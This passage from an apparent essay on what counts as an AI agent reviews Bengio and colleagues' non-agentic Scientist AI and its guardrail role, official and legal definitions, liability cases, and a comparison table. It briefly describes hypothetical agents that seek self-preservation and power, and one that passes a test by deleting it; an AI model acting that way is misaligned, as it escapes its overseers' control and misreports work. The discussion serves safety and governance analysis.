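*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that are deliberately designed not to be agents. It argues that the worst dangers come from combining great ability with agency, because a very capable agent might acquire a goal that nobody chose, and almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself and gain power. The paper also argues that understanding the world doesn't require acting on it, so developers could build systems that only understand it.

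The proposed alternative, the Scientist AI, would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Someone could ask how likely a drug is to shrink a tumour and get an estimate, with reasons. The system would have no goal that depended on whether anyone gave the drug to a patient.

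Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system: speeding up science, helping people build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm. If people had set a limit of 1% and the estimate was 3%, the action would not go ahead.

They also describe ways to keep a system from developing agency. One is to define the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, which removes any reward for influencing people. Another is for users to ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect. Otherwise, a system that aimed only at accuracy might favour forecasts that make themselves come true, as a published election forecast could by swaying voters.

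The Scientist AI would still be an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, with questions as its percepts and answers as its actions. "Non-agentic" here means the system has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Butlin, who holds that a model trained only to predict text isn't an agent, makes about the same distinction.

However, a scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent. For example, a programmer could write a loop that queries the system for which of ten commands is most likely to make a test pass, runs that command, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The predictor would still only estimate probabilities, but the loop and predictor together would sense, act and respond to the results, as Franklin and Graesser require, and would probably meet Bent's requirements too. Shavit and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers were already making language models more agentic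 this way, for example by letting them run code and browse the web.

The objection seems correct, but it doesn't defeat the proposal. It shows that "non-agentic" describes a component and can't guarantee anything about the systems people build from it. The agent in the example would have the goal its programmer wrote into the loop, and the predictor wouldn't need to add a hidden one. If the training worked as planned, this would remove the danger of a goal that nobody chose. Badly chosen goals would still be dangerous, since the action most likely to make a test pass may be deleting the test. Malicious users would also remain a danger, which Bengio and colleagues mention.

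It is uncertain whether the training would work as planned. Bengio and colleagues present a research plan and argue for it, deliberately without equations, but they have no results from a finished system. They emphasise the guardrail partly because they think society may build powerful agents anyway. That use may be the most robust, because a good estimate of harm is valuable even if the agent it checks is built from a similar predictor.

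### Official definitions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "AI system" but not "agent". An AI system runs on machines, operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so learning is optional. It infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Both a chatbot that answers one question and a coding agent fit this definition. An ordinary thermostat doesn't, because it follows a rule written entirely by people and infers nothing.

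Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes its definition of agentic AI as systems that use AI agents to plan "across multiple steps" towards specified objectives. According to the framework, there is no consensus on what an agent is. It instead lists common features, namely some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal set by the user.

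The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) described AI agents as systems that developers design to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. The agents pursue these goals with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. This describes how developers build agents, so it excludes thermostats, but it was not written as a legal test.

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries, and was published in July. Its glossary defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt while carrying out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all "with little to no human oversight". Examples of interacting include creating files and delegating tasks to other agents. The glossary's definitions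 are meant only for terms as used in that document.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its definition, like the EU's, covers AI systems in general and allows for varying levels of autonomy. In February 2026 the institute announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agents' security and ability to work together. Raji and Bashir found that no government except Singapore had a governance framework specifically for agentic AI, and they name the EU and the United States among those without one.

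The 2026 definitions are more alike than the academic ones. In all of them, an agent pursues a goal and has some power to act. None requires an agent to be mobile or distributed, to keep learning after deployment, or to delegate work, though an agent may delegate.

### Does being called an agent create any duties?

Whether a system counts as an agent mostly doesn't change the legal duties that apply to it. Singapore's framework is voluntary, and the safety report and the Singapore Consensus are not laws. The AI Act imposes duties on the people and companies that provide or use AI systems, but these depend mainly on how risky the use is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A program that sorts job applications may be high-risk even if it isn't much of an agent, and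 an agent that reorganises holiday photographs probably isn't high-risk.

A system's ability to learn can matter more in law than whether it is called an agent. Blycha and colleagues note that, under a 2024 EU directive on product liability, whether a product is defective depends partly on its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A company that sells a continually learning system might therefore be liable for behaviour the system learned after the sale.

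The computer scientist's definition of an agent has mattered little in legal cases so far. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), for example, a chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though Bent would probably not count a simple chatbot as an agent.

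In July 2024, the US court hearing *Mobley v Workday* allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of someone who acts for another. The alleged agent was the company, so the claim would make sense even if its software were a basic classifier.

Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident, that allegedly involved the company's agents. They say the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Neither allegation depends on a definition of "agent".

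Safety researchers mostly want to keep responsibility with people. Chan and colleagues say that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility onto it, and they compare developers to employers who are liable for the employees they negligently hire. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. In their cheesecake story, the model's developer, the company that deployed it, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase. Without agreed standards of care, each could blame the others.

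The word "agent" would matter much more if legislators attached a duty to it. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether the deployer of an agent should be strictly liable, which means liable for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. They are promoting their own registration scheme, so they have an interest in presenting existing law as inadequate, but the question is real. Their definition covers any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each action.

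Under a strict-liability law with that wording, a coding agent's legal status could change when its user switched on automatic approval. This might be reasonable, since the user gives up a safeguard. But the law might also encourage companies to make users click "approve" hundreds of times just to avoid liability. Duties could instead depend on an agent's level of autonomy, as Feng and colleagues' proposed certificates could allow. That would partly avoid the problem, because the agent's legal status would no longer depend on a single setting.

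### The six test systems under four definitions

| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Bent | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single-question chatbot | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, even if a user supervises it |
| Fleet of coding agents | Yes | Each instance, and perhaps the whole | Probably | Each instance, but the whole is unclear |
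| Program that moves between servers | Yes | Yes | Only if it plans | Only if it uses AI to plan |

The first column is uniform because Russell and Norvig's definition excludes almost nothing. The other verdicts need some explanation.

Franklin and Graesser count a **thermostat** as an agent because the heat it produces changes the temperature it senses next. It fails Bent's second requirement because it reacts to the temperature without planning any steps. The Singapore definition also requires plans. A more elaborate controller might meet Bent's requirement. Bent gives a smart home system that remembers its residents' preferences as an example of the lowest level of temporal coherence.

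Franklin and Graesser reject the **payroll program** because its payments normally have no effect on the hours it reads the next month. It does better than the thermostat on part of Bent's test, because its payments are lasting and measurable and it may keep a record of earlier months. But it follows the same steps whatever happens, so it doesn't plan or adapt its goals.

A **single-question chatbot** could pass Franklin and Graesser's test only if its half-written answer counted as part of its environment, which seems a strained reading. Bent explicitly excludes simple chatbots. The chatbot also falls short of the Singapore definition because it can write a plan but has no means of carrying it out.

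Bent's doubt about language models with tools mostly doesn't apply to coding agents. A coding agent's edits stay in the files, it tries another method when a test fails, and it keeps a record of the task. Her third requirement is that state persist between interactions. The task record is enough if an interaction is one tool call, but the agent also needs saved notes if an interaction is a whole session.

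An agent whose user approves every command has more than "little to no human oversight". It should still count as an agent under the Singapore definition, which concerns what an AI can do, because it could work without the approvals. It would not count under Blycha and colleagues' wording.

Each instance in a fleet of coding agents counts as an agent wherever a single coding agent does, but it is less certain whether the whole fleet does. The fleet edits the project and later reads the result, so it could be one agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition if it also had a single agenda. It would most easily meet Bent's requirement of a persistent state if its orchestrator kept a list of finished parts and changed the plan when a part failed. The Singapore definition fits an orchestrator that is itself a language-model agent, because delegating is one of its examples, but it doesn't settle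 whether the orchestrator and its helpers together form another agent.

A program that moves between servers satisfies Franklin and Graesser's definition, because moving to another shop's computer changes what it will read next. It also carries its state with it, as Bent requires. But if it visits five shops in a fixed order, it isn't planning, and if it only reads prices, it hardly changes anything. A program that chose its next shop based on earlier prices and then bought the tickets would probably pass. The Singapore definition applies only to an AI, so a hand-written Telescript program fails it, while a language-model agent would pass whether or not it moved.
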